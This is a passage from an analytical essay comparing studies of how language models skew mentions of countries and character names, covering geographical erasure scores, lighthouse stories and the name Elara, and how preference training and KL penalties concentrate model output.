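Keeping only the sentences with the lowest perplexity probably raises the share of common countries, since it selects for likely continuations. In a sentence of 25 tokens, replacing a one-token name with one a hundred times less likely raises the perplexity by about 20%, if nothing else changes. That could easily decide which sentences rank in the top five. The selection may also favour sentences that repeat the prompted country, because a name that has just occurred is likely to occur again, which would make the shares more equal. The net effect depends on how many sentences the researchers generated for each one they kept. They don't report this number, the temperature or any sampling cut-off. Suau and colleagues sampled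 from only the ten most likely tokens at each step, which excludes unlikely names. If the country study used the same setting, decoding alone could have widened the gap.

Forcing on expert units also makes the models behave abnormally. With Argentina's units forced on and the English prompt "In Colombia", most of BLOOM's sample continuations are in Spanish, and many are barely coherent in either language. Across all eight languages, 5.85% of BLOOM's sentences, about 52,000 of 898,000, were in a different language from the prompt. Running the same prompts without forcing would have shown how much the intervention changed the shares.

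### Two languages that BLOOM barely knew

The top-10 share was higher in all eight languages, but seven of them have results from BLOOM alone. Whatever makes BLOOM favour certain countries in French may well do so in Arabic too, so the eight results are weaker evidence than eight independent tests would be.

Korean and Russian are also unsuitable because BLOOM's developers left them out of the training data, as Yong, Schoelkopf and colleagues point out in *BLOOM+1* (2022). Some Russian got in by accident. *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (2022) checked the language of sentences in a 1% sample of the collection's documents and identified 0.03% as Russian and 46% as English. More than half of the Russian was in documents labelled as English.

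BLOOM's Russian and Korean sentences are therefore little evidence of how a model treats a language it was properly trained on. With so little training text, the model may have carried over associations from other languages. When it failed to continue a Korean prompt in Korean, it most often switched to Japanese, another language its developers had not deliberately included. Korean was also the only language in which skewness was not higher than in the news. This could be a side effect of poor text rather than a real exception to favouritism, but the poor text also makes the higher top-10 share in Korean weak support for the general finding.

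Faisal and Anastasopoulos acknowledge other limits. Treating the country as the unit hides differences within countries, and computing costs restricted the study to 69 countries and 13 languages, with text generated in only eight of those languages. They also caution that they generated a large pool of text from a small number of examples. With over 100,000 sentences per setting, chance alone is unlikely to explain a difference in top-10 shares. But generating more sentences from the same templates and the same few hundred news examples cannot correct any bias in those templates or examples.

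### Whether newer models behave the same way

Both generating models were small even by 2022 standards. GPT-2 medium has about 345 million parameters and BLOOM-560m has about 560 million, while the full version of BLOOM has 176 billion. The two generating models are also base models rather than assistants. Nobody seems to have repeated the study on models released in 2025 or 2026.

Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) came closest to repeating this study in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*. They also found country-specific parts of a model and forced them on, using versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, both from 2024. They worked with features from sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons. Sparse autoencoders are additional networks that break down a model's internal activity into features that are easier to interpret. For example, one feature responded to olives and olive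 oil, and was common to Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey. From 4,334 statements about the cultures of 22 countries, they computed an average profile of features for each country. They then gave the model creative writing prompts and checked which profile each response most resembled.

When the prompt gave no hint of a country, 33.1% of responses from Gemma-2-9B were closest to the United States and 26.9% to the United Kingdom. An even split among the 22 countries would give each about 4.5%. Adding "I am from" and the name of a country reduced these shares to 19.8% and 15.5% in the pooled responses for all countries. Responses therefore often followed the model's strong default rather than the country in the prompt, much as Faisal and Anastasopoulos found.

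Khanuja and colleagues also report an index of how far the shares are from an even split. It fell from 0.333 without a named country to 0.115 with one, and to 0.051 and 0.045 in the two conditions where they pushed the model's features towards the target country. In Gemma-2-9B, this intervention also brought out rarer cultural details. Two language models judged responses from the intervention alone to be rarer in 53% of comparisons, and responses to prompts that only named the country to be rarer in 17%. The model evidently contains more information about less prominent cultures than its responses normally include.

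These results don't settle whether the model amplifies the gap in its training text. They compare its output with an even split over 22 countries, or about 4.5% each, but the United States and the United Kingdom presumably have much larger shares of the training text. The study also measures how closely a story resembles each country's profile, not how often it mentions the country, so a story may resemble the American profile without naming anything American. England and Scotland have profiles separate from the United Kingdom's, so the British share depends on how similar the three are.

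Two other studies find a similar default by different methods. *The Culture Within* (2026) measured how much a model's internal state changes when a prompt names one of 75 countries. In the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models it tested, naming the United States made the least difference, so a model given no country behaves much as if the country were the United States. *Location Not Found* (2026) reports that multilingual models often give the American answer to questions whose answer depends on the place. It also uses the term "representation score", but for a different measure. These findings make it more likely that a preference for the United States persists in models newer than GPT-2 and BLOOM. Like the country study, however, they do not compare the models with their training text.

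Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, studied "geopolitical bias" in the sense of which country a model favours. They made models choose between two countries in paired scenarios, compared seven base models with their post-trained versions, and traced the bias to post-training. A model can mention a country often and still favour others over it, so their result neither supports nor contradicts a claim about how often models name countries.

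## The view that models reproduce their training text: the erasure study

The country study couldn't show whether GPT-2 and BLOOM had added to the imbalance in their training text, because the researchers did not count mentions of countries in that text. A team at Amazon made such a count for a different group of models, in a December 2023 paper on the countries that models underpredict. GPT-2, for example, gives "I live in Canada" nine times the probability of "I live in Pakistan", although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers. The team, Schwöbel and colleagues, call this kind of shortfall geographical erasure, a term from research on colonialism, and identify the training text as its likely source.

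### From prompts to country shares

The study generates no text. For a prompt c, such as "I live in", the researchers computed the probability P(c, x_i) of the prompt followed by the name of country x_i. They did this for 127 countries and divided each result by the total:

q_i = P(c, x_i) / (P(c, x_1) + P(c, x_2) + … + P(c, x_127))

The shares q_i add up to 1 regardless of how much probability the model gives to continuations that name no country, such as "a small house". When a country has several names, such as "UK" and "United Kingdom", the researchers added up the probabilities of those names.

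Schwöbel and colleagues worry that names made of several tokens receive lower probabilities, which would mostly affect poor countries. *Richer Countries and Richer Representations* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) found that BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, tends to split the names of poorer countries into more tokens. Country names that are a single token in BERT occur about 75,000 times each on average in its training text, and names of four or more tokens about 4,300 times. But splitting a name need not make it less likely. If "anda" almost always follows "U" and "g", having to predict it as a separate token barely lowers the probability of the full name. The number of tokens is probably more a sign that a name is rare than a cause of the model producing it less often.

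Because a single wording might give odd results, the researchers had ChatGPT rephrase "I am from" and kept 16 versions, including "I was born in", "I am a citizen of" and "My roots are in". They also varied the subject, as in "She lives in", for a total of 955 prompts. The main results average the shares over these prompts, with more weight on prompts to which the model assigns a higher probability, so short, everyday wordings presumably count the most.

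The ten models, ranging from 117 million to 20 billion parameters, were four sizes of GPT-2, three of GPT-Neo, the related GPT-NeoX, and two of OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA. Schwöbel and colleagues used each country's number of English speakers as the reference distribution because the models had learned mainly from English text. They took the figures from a Wikipedia list covering 127 countries. They caution that such figures often rely on self-reports, mix very different levels of proficiency, and are missing for much of central Africa.

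### The erasure measure

A country belongs to the erasure set if its reference share p_i is more than r times its share q_i in the model. The study uses r = 3. The erasure score then adds up the shortfalls of the countries in the set:

ER = sum of p_i ln(p_i / q_i) over the erasure set

Taking the logarithm of the ratio makes the score sensitive to small countries, and multiplying by p_i gives more weight to countries with many English speakers.

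| Country | Reference share p | Model's share q | p/q | p ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.73 | −0.127 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.83 | −0.046 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.139 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 3.33 | 0.120 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 2.50 | 0.046 |

Only country 4 has a ratio above 3, so the score is 0.120. The sum of the last column, 0.132, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero only when the two are identical. ER is the part of the KL divergence that comes from the erasure set. As r approaches zero, the set grows to include every country and ER becomes the KL divergence.

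Schwöbel and colleagues chose a threshold of 3 because it was the whole number that brought ER closest to the KL divergence for all ten models. The two are also close in the table, but only because the terms for the other four countries nearly cancel out. The threshold is therefore a mathematical convenience and doesn't mark the point at which neglect becomes harmful. The researchers mention an alternative from American employment guidelines, which treat a selection rate below 80% of another group's as substantially different. That would correspond to r = 1.25, which would add countries 3 and 5 to the erasure set and raise the score from 0.120 to 0.305.

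The measure's name also implies an injustice, which the arithmetic cannot establish. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) argue in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* that a claim of erasure has to specify what knowledge the output should reflect and which unjust pattern it continues. Measuring how far continuations of "I live in" depart from population does not settle whether they should reflect population.

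### Which countries the models under-predict

In the larger OpenLLaMA model, all 955 prompts showed some erasure. The model's erasure set for the averaged shares contained Pakistan, Nigeria, Uganda, Bangladesh, Iraq, Madagascar and Eswatini. Of the 127 countries, 105 were in no model's erasure set, and five (Eswatini, Madagascar, Nigeria, Pakistan and Uganda) were in the sets of all ten models.

Nigeria, Pakistan and Uganda are among the twelve countries with the most English speakers on the researchers' list, so even a moderate probability leaves them far short of their reference share. Newer models don't track population closely either. *Location Not Found*, the study of questions whose answers depend on the place, also examined which places multilingual models favour among those that share a language. It found that the logarithm of a place's speaking population explained 41% of the variation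 in this bias, while the population itself explained only 14%. If a country's share of a model's output grew with the logarithm of its population, the most populous countries would fall furthest short of a proportional share. This might help explain the results for Nigeria and Pakistan, but not for Eswatini, which has about a million people.

Model size made little difference. Schwöbel and colleagues suggest that this is because even the smallest models can learn how often each country occurs.

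### The comparison with the Pile

The GPT-Neo models and GPT-NeoX were trained on the Pile, an open collection of 800 gigabytes of text from 22 sources, according to *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). Schwöbel and colleagues counted the mentions of each country in the Pile, including mentions under alternative names, and weighted each source by how many times the models went through it in training. They could then compare GPT-NeoX, the training text and the population figures.

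| Distribution tested | Reference | Erasure score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX | English-speaking population | 0.46 |
| The Pile | English-speaking population | 0.46 |
| GPT-NeoX | The Pile | 0.08 |

The model falls as far short of the population figures as its training text does, and it is much closer to that text than to the population. For individual countries in GPT-NeoX's erasure set, the model's shares were also similar to those in the Pile and far below those in the population. This is the main evidence for reproduction, and more direct than anything in the country study. Schwöbel and colleagues still describe it as a correlation. They did not test the effect of changing the training text, and they note that a model's architecture and training method could also reduce or worsen an imbalance.

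### How much amplification a score of 0.08 allows

Every country in the erasure set adds more than p_i × ln 3, or about 1.1 times its reference share, to the score. GPT-NeoX's score of 0.08 therefore means that the countries it under-predicts by more than a factor of three account for less than 8% of country mentions in the Pile. This rules out extreme amplification across much of the distribution.

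A low erasure score doesn't rule out moderate amplification. If the model halves a country's share, the ratio is only 2 and the country adds nothing to the score. Suppose that mentions of 127 countries follow Zipf's law exactly and that a model sharpens their shares as a temperature of 0.8 would. The leading country rises from 18% to 29% of mentions and the rarest falls from 0.15% to 0.07%, yet the erasure score is zero. It is still zero at a temperature of 0.75 and reaches 0.14 at 0.7. The 0.08 for GPT-NeoX could thus come from a fairly strong, systematic bias towards common countries, or from a few countries that the model under-produces for unrelated reasons. A plot of the model's share against the training share for all 127 countries would distinguish the two.

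The matching scores of 0.46 don't settle this either. In an appendix, Schwöbel and colleagues varied the temperature of the smallest GPT-2 to test whether that alone could reduce its erasure against population. The best temperature, 0.948, lowered the score only from 0.572 to 0.564. Near that temperature, sharpening barely changes the score. If the same holds for GPT-NeoX, it could have slightly sharpened the shares in its training text and still have almost the same score as that text.

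### Counts from all contexts, prompts from one

The Pile counts include every mention of a country, whatever the subject. *The Pile* (2021), which introduced the collection, lists PubMed Central, FreeLaw and PhilPapers among its sources, and medical, legal and philosophical texts rarely state where someone lives. The prompts also differ in meaning, since people tend to write "My roots are in" when they live somewhere else.

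*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) shows how much such a mismatch can matter. It compared the gender balance of 62 occupations in pictures by Stable Diffusion with that in the model's training images. The model appeared to move the balance 12.6 percentage points further from even, partly because captions often specify gender when it is unexpected, while the researchers' prompts never did. For mechanics, 68% of captions for women specified gender, compared with 30% of those for men. When the researchers used only training images whose captions resembled the prompts and did not mention gender, the gap fell to 4.4 points, so about two thirds of the apparent amplification had come from the mismatch.

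In a language model the effect can be smaller. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 prompts such as "In 1960 there" and looked for the first year after which the model preferred "is" or "will" to "was". After the main stage of pretraining, this was 2021 in the smaller model and 2022 in the larger one. Counts of that exact phrase in the training text gave 2020, while looser counts of years and verbs in the same sentence gave 2017. After a second stage of training on a smaller, curated collection, both methods were within a year of both models, so exact counts were clearly better only after the main stage.

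The mismatch could have raised or lowered the erasure study's figure of 0.08. Counting "I live in Uganda" and similar phrases in the Pile would have been a better test, although the rarest countries might have had too few matches.

*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) reached the opposite conclusion using an open training collection, but it has a similar difficulty. It found that the base model OLMo 7B associated 220 occupations with women slightly less often than its training text did. The researchers counted gendered words in sentences of the training text, but classified each generated response as a whole and discarded any that mentioned both genders. Discarding mixed responses can exaggerate an imbalance. If every response contained two gendered words and each were male 70% of the time, independently of the other, 84% of the remaining responses would be male. In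 practice the two words often refer to the same person, which weakens the effect, but the reported amplification was also slight, so a weaker effect might still explain it.

Newer evidence for reproduction comes from Mozafari and colleagues, who counted mentions of 2,000 entities in OLMo's training text. They asked two OLMo assistants which of two entities was more popular and turned the answers into rankings. The average rank correlation with the training counts was 0.74 for the smaller model and 0.80 for the larger one, but only 0.28 and 0.31 among the 200 least-mentioned entities of each type. The result shows that training counts shape which entities a model ranks as more popular, but it can't distinguish reproduction from amplification. A model that doubled every gap between common and rare entities would keep them in the same order and have the same rank correlation.

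### The fine-tuning remedy

The erasure score is a smooth function of a model's probabilities almost everywhere, so training can reduce it directly. Schwöbel and colleagues tried this on the smallest GPT-2, adjusting only its bias terms, the constants it adds in its calculations. They trained it for five passes through part of the 955 prompts and tested it on the rest. Average erasure on the test prompts fell from 0.61 to 0.007. The improvement carried over well to new pronouns and less well to new verbs.

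Correcting only the countries in the erasure set raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 24.7 to 25.9, or about 5%. Minimising the full KL divergence, which corrects every country, raised it by almost 20%.

Zhou and colleagues had earlier tried to help neglected countries by training BERT further on 1,000 Wikipedia sentences about each of 20 randomly chosen countries. BERT's performance at filling in the names of those countries rose by 13%, but fell by 3% for the others. The erasure score needs no new text, only a target share for each country.

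The method trains the model to give the same country shares after every prompt, which could be a drawback when the context points to one country. In a story set in Lima, for example, "I live in" should usually be followed by "Peru". Schwöbel and colleagues did not test whether the adjusted model still follows such context, or whether it mentions Pakistan and Nigeria more often in ordinary text.

Later work aims at a more general skill. *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* (2024) describes training a model on a list of possible answers with a chosen probability for each, with the expectation that it will also spread its answers in tasks it has not seen. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, trained 12 assistants to draw random numbers from specified distributions. The models then also gave more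 varied answers when asked for a random name, city or food. In these tests, the number of first tokens that together held 90% of the probability grew ten- to a hundredfold. Some models became worse at arithmetic. More varied answers do not necessarily appear in the right proportions, and for countries someone would still have to choose those proportions.

### Why the two country studies can both be right

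The erasure study's scores describe the probabilities from which a program would draw text. Readers can easily mistake the study for one of generated text. Schwöbel writes on a personal website that many countries "are mentioned much less often" than their populations imply, and Liu and colleagues describe the study as an examination of generated text.

Schwöbel and colleagues call their figure a lower bound on erasure in sampled text, because common decoding rules exclude unlikely names. This is a reasonable expectation, but it isn't mathematically guaranteed. A rare country that isn't excluded becomes more likely when the program rescales the remaining probabilities, and in the temperature experiment a setting slightly below 1 reduced erasure a little.

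The country study examined generated text but compared it with news. Suppose the ten leading countries have 40% of country mentions in the news and 50% in a model's training text. The model learns the 50% exactly, and decoding raises it to 55%. Faisal and Anastasopoulos would compare 55% with the 40% in the news and report amplification. Schwöbel and colleagues would compare the learned 50% with the 50% in the training text and report reproduction. Both would be correct about the same model, although decoding would have added only 5 of the 15 extra percentage points. Both studies used the 345-million-parameter GPT-2, but neither counted countries in its training text.

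Both studies also used only base models, and later training can change the shares. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) follows OLMo 3 through post-training as it writes about people with given occupations. Each successive stage raised the odds that the model would make the person a woman. In the text for supervised fine-tuning, female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7%, too little to explain the change. A base model that closely matches its training text may therefore stop matching it after post-training.

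## The view that models have favourites that were never common: post-training

Current assistants also over-produce some entities that were never common in their training text. When a user asks for a story without further instructions, the assistant often writes about a lighthouse keeper called Elias or a woman called Elara.

### The lighthouse stories

Hamilton and Mimno sent each of five versions of the request "Write a story" 1,000 times to each of four models. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small reasoning version of OLMo. The 20,000 stories came to 12.8 million words. Another model picked out the characters' names, the places and the professions, and a statistical test identified eleven words as the most common: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the place "lighthouse", and the professions keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor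 and conductor. At least one of these words occurs in 88.3% of the stories. Half the stories contain a lighthouse, and a quarter have a character named Elias.

To look for a source, the researchers counted the same words in 2,700 English novels published between 2007 and 2021 and in OLMo 3's training text, using a classifier to separate fiction from other writing. The table gives some of the rates per million words.

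| Word | Generated stories | Published novels | Fiction in pretraining text | Stories in post-training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| baker | 161 | 20 | 10.6 | 11.9 |

Elias is about 900 times as frequent in the generated stories as in the novels. Amateur fiction from Reddit has rates similar to those in the novels. The classifier mislabels some non-fiction as fiction, which dilutes the rates in the last two columns, but not nearly enough to explain the gaps.

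The rates for generated stories pool four models that differ widely. Gemini uses the name Elias 10,752 times per million words, and Claude uses it only 9 times. GPT's usual name is Mara and OLMo's is Elara, while Claude gave 56% of its stories the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". Since the training text in the table is OLMo's, the fairest comparison is with OLMo's stories. They contain Elara 6,625 times per million words, about 60 times the rate in the post-training stories and more than 5,000 times the rate in the pretraining fiction.

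### What the word counts leave unexplained

Elias appears in 5,294 of the generated stories, compared with 1,263 for Thomas and 685 for Sarah, although Thomas and Sarah are presumably far more common in human fiction. This is strong evidence against the idea that models only widen the frequency gaps in their pretraining text, because then the most common names would gain most and the order would stay the same.

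Lighthouses aren't common in the post-training text either. Hamilton and Mimno found 78,958 stories in it, of which 3,053 (3.9%) contain any of the eleven words. Many of the other stories are fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, and some include adult content. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that the words' prevalence in the data does not explain their dominance in the output. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, whose study of names is discussed below, therefore go too far when they describe the pattern as traced to those 3,053 stories.

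Hamilton and Mimno suggest that post-training may teach models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which leaves the "safest" stories. They did not test this, and it is probably not the whole explanation. If a model avoided four fifths of the post-training stories, and none of those contained any of the eleven words, the words would occur in 19% of the remaining stories, still far below 88%.

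Context also complicates this comparison, as it did the erasure study. About three quarters of the post-training stories come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, or from datasets derived from it. Users in these conversations often say what they want a story to be about. The prompt "Write a story" supplies no characters, so the model's stories should be compared with the small set of training stories that answer similarly bare requests. Nobody has counted the names in that set. If lighthouse stories are common there, the model may be exaggerating the pattern much less than the overall rates suggest. Hamilton and Mimno report similar behaviour with more complex prompts but give no figures.

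It is also unclear at which stage the names enter. The eleven words are more common in the data for later stages, appearing in 3.0% of stories for supervised fine-tuning (continued training on example responses), 8.0% for preference training and 10.9% for reinforcement learning. In the preference data, however, the researchers looked only at the better response in each pair. A model learns from the difference between the two responses, so if the rejected stories mention Elara just as often, the pairs would not teach it to use the name more. A more direct test would be to generate stories with the versions of OLMo saved after each stage.

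### Character names in twenty models

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026), a larger study, suggests that the names don't depend on the request being bare. Its models wrote stories that had to include five given objects in a fixed order. The 44,782 stories, in English, Spanish, French and German, contain about 58,000 characters with proper names. The 20 models are versions of ten underlying ones, with text, image and reasoning versions counted separately.

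They measured concentration with the collision probability, corrected for sample size as described earlier. Under ordinary prompting, two characters drawn at random from one model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time. On average, 21% of a model's characters had its most common name, and 46% had one of its top five. These averages exclude Llama 3.3 70B, which rarely names its characters.

In English, Elara accounted for 18.0% of named characters. Jacob, the most popular name in the American birth register for 2008, accounted for 0.7% of babies. Birth registers are a poor reference for fiction, where writers may choose unusual names, but no register or genre of novels is likely to have a name at 18%. The second most common English name, Tiber at 12.3%, came only from Gemma. French was an exception to the pattern of unpopular favourites, as Leo led both the generated names, at 16.6%,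 and the births, at 0.7%. Here a model may have exaggerated a name that was already common.

Names were also less concentrated in four of the five model families tested when the models received the objects as pictures instead of words. In the Qwen models, the collision probability fell by 42% to 90%. Letting a model reason before writing did not reduce the concentration.

### What happens when a prompt bans the favourites

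Mozo Quesada and colleagues also gave each model a list of its own 20 most common names and told it not to use them. New favourites appeared, with Hemlock replacing Tiber in Gemma, Veyra replacing Elias in Ministral, and Zog replacing Elara in Qwen 3.6. They call this a balloon effect, because squeezing the distribution in one place makes it bulge in another.

Overall concentration did fall, though. Counting the old and new favourites together, the average collision probability fell from about 7% to 1.6%, and the leading name's share fell from 21% to 8%. The paper's statement that the new names concentrate "just as heavily" fits individual models better than the average. The clearest case is Llama, which gave characters proper names in only 12% of its stories before it received the list, then used Zorvath 78 times and Zephyrine 73 times in about 200 stories.

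Banning names also made the remaining ones less realistic. The share of English names that occur in the American register fell from 52% to 20%, and the German share fell from 43% to 9%. If the model's distribution of names were ordinary apart from its favourites, we would expect names like Thomas and Sarah to replace them. But a list of banned names may suggest that the user wants unusual names, so the experiment can't show what the model's distribution would look like without its favourites. A vaguer instruction to avoid clichéd names had no significant effect.

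### How preference training changes the shares

The mathematics of preference training shows how a rare name could become a favourite. In the standard method, the developers fit a reward r(y) to raters' choices between pairs of responses. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that raters prefer response a to response b with probability

1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

Training then looks for the distribution π that maximises the average reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference model, π_ref. The reference is usually the model as it was before this stage. For a given prompt, the quantity to maximise is

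J(π) = sum of π(y) r(y) − β × sum of π(y) ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The second sum is the KL divergence between the new model and the reference, and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the maximum, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the first formula turns it into

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π, π*)

Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero when π equals π*. The best policy's probabilities are therefore the reference model's probabilities times exp(r/β), rescaled to sum to 1. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same result by setting derivatives to zero.

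Because of the exponential, a small difference in reward can offset a large difference in probability. Suppose one name is 100 times less likely than another under the reference model and β is 0.1. The two names become equally likely if the rarer one's reward is higher by 0.1 × ln 100, or 0.46. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that difference corresponds to a mild preference, with raters choosing the story with the rarer name 61% of the time.

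### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters systematically reward familiar text. Psychologists have long found that people like things they have met before and tend to believe statements that are easy to process. To model this typicality bias, the researchers split the reward into the response's real usefulness, u(y), and a bonus for being likely under the base model:

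r(y) = u(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

Putting this into the formula for the best policy gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(u(y)/β)

When several responses are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, which leaves the reference distribution raised to the power 1 + α/β. This has the same form as sampling at a temperature of β/(α + β), except that it applies to whole responses instead of single tokens. If α/β is 0.43, distribution A from the earlier worked example becomes B, as it did at a temperature of 0.7.

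The evidence for the bias comes mainly from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored responses separately for correctness and helpfulness. *Verbalized Sampling* examines 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores. The response with the higher average log probability per token tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. When a response's typicality was one standard deviation higher, its odds of being scored as the more helpful of the pair were 1.4 to 1.5 times as high.

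In a second test, five base models gave the preferred response a higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs from four preference datasets. This is weaker evidence, because better responses may also be more likely. One of the datasets uses judgements from GPT-4 instead of people. The same doubt applies to HelpSteer to a lesser degree, since two equally correct responses can differ in clarity. Still, the HelpSteer result makes some bias towards typical text quite plausible.

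Typicality bias could explain why a model gives the same one-word answer nearly every time, but at the estimated strength it would barely affect the names in a long story. The estimate of 0.57 applies to the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the response. In a 500-token story, using a one-token name that is 100 times less likely than an alternative lowers the total by 4.6 but the average by only 0.009. With the average and a β of 0.1, the rarer name loses about 5% relative to the common one. If the same estimate held for an answer consisting only of the name, the gap would grow by a factor of more than 100 billion.

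### Inherited and created favourites

Typicality bias and ordinary rewards both concentrate output, but they favour different entities. The table shows the effect of each on distribution A. In the third column, raters reward typicality with α equal to β. In the fourth, typicality has no effect and β is 0.1. Responses that mention the rarest entity there receive an extra reward of 0.3, which corresponds to raters choosing them 57% of the time.

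| Entity | Reference share | With typicality bias | With a reward for the rarest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| Collision probability | 0.275 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

The collision probability rises in both cases. Typicality bias keeps the entities in the same order, so the favourite is the one that was already most common, whereas the extra reward makes the rarest entity the favourite.

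Claude 4 Sonnet's preference for California seems to be inherited from pretraining. When Zhang and colleagues asked the model 100 times to name an American state, it answered "California" 95 times, and California is among the states mentioned most often on the web. A preference for the name Elara can't be inherited in this way. Typicality bias would work against the name, because a base model gives a low probability to a name that was rare in its training data.

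The overuse of Elara could still come from the post-training text. Elara is the most frequent of the three names in both the post-training stories and OLMo's stories, followed by Elias and then Mara. Raising the post-training rates to the power 2.7 roughly reproduces the gaps between the names in OLMo's stories. This is only a hint, since it rests on three names that the researchers chose because the models use them so much. The professions don't fit the pattern. "Mayor" is nearly three times as frequent as "keeper" in the post-training stories, but "keeper" is more than twice as frequent as "mayor" in OLMo's. Sharpening can't reverse an order, so something else must favour keepers, perhaps that stories about lighthouses tend to include them.

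A model may also pick up other models' favourites from its post-training text, because developers generate much of that text with existing assistants. The name Elara is 90 times as frequent in OLMo's post-training stories as in its pretraining fiction, which would be hard to explain if people had written all those stories. Training on text from the same assistants might explain why models from competing companies use the same few names, but not where the first model got them.

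### Why a KL penalty does not preserve diversity

Without a penalty, the best policy is to give the response with the highest reward every time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes this as an unavoidable collapse. The penalty prevents a complete collapse, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* shows that every response with some probability under the reference model keeps a nonzero probability. That probability may still be very small. In the table, typicality bias cuts the rarest entity's probability from 5% to 1% with the penalty in place.

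*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the concentration is built into the objective. The distribution that training aims for depends on the rewards, the reference model, and the type and strength of the penalty. With the weak penalties commonly used, that target often has most of its probability on a few responses. At a penalty weight (β) of 0.02, for example, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies a response's odds by about 150. If two correct answers earn the same reward, the target keeps the reference model's ratio between them, so an answer that was 100 times likelier stays 100 times likelier.

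*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* reports that reversing the direction of the KL divergence, which is not symmetric, still gives a concentrated target under the same common settings. Many researchers had expected the reversal to preserve more variety. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy called MARA, which changes the target so that it has several peaks. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the collapse to maximising average reward, which the KL penalty only opposes. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that a model gains less from repeating itself.

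These results describe the best possible policy. Actual training stops well short of it, and some developers leave out the penalty, so one has to measure how much diversity a model loses in practice.

### The stage at which diversity falls

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) made such measurements on 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. They collected 16 responses to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks and computed the average difference in meaning between responses. The table shows how many percentage points of the base model's diversity each stage removed or restored. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model.

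| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its diversity before training on preference pairs. Its fine-tuning data consists of about 2.3 million worked solutions from only two other models. The Instruct version used a wider range of sources and lost more at the preference stage. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the stage at which diversity falls varies with the training data, not just the method. But the two versions are not independent, because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model and restored some of the diversity that model had lost.

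This casts doubt on the view that typicality bias in human ratings is the main cause. Supervised fine-tuning involves no ratings, although the models that wrote the examples had themselves been post-trained and may have passed on its effects. Reinforcement learning also had a milder effect than the theory suggests. It changed diversity by only a few points, even though the Think and Instruct versions had no KL penalty at that stage.

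On story prompts, the Think model's diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure of varied vocabulary rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so its stories became more similar even as their wording became more varied. A model acting as judge preferred them to the base model's stories more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero versions kept almost all their diversity in this task but did no better than the base model. These results suggest that the narrowing of OLMo's stories had largely happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, when only 3% of the stories in the data contained any of Hamilton and Mimno's words. None of the measures counts names, so they can't show when Elara became a favourite.

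### Asking for a distribution instead of an answer

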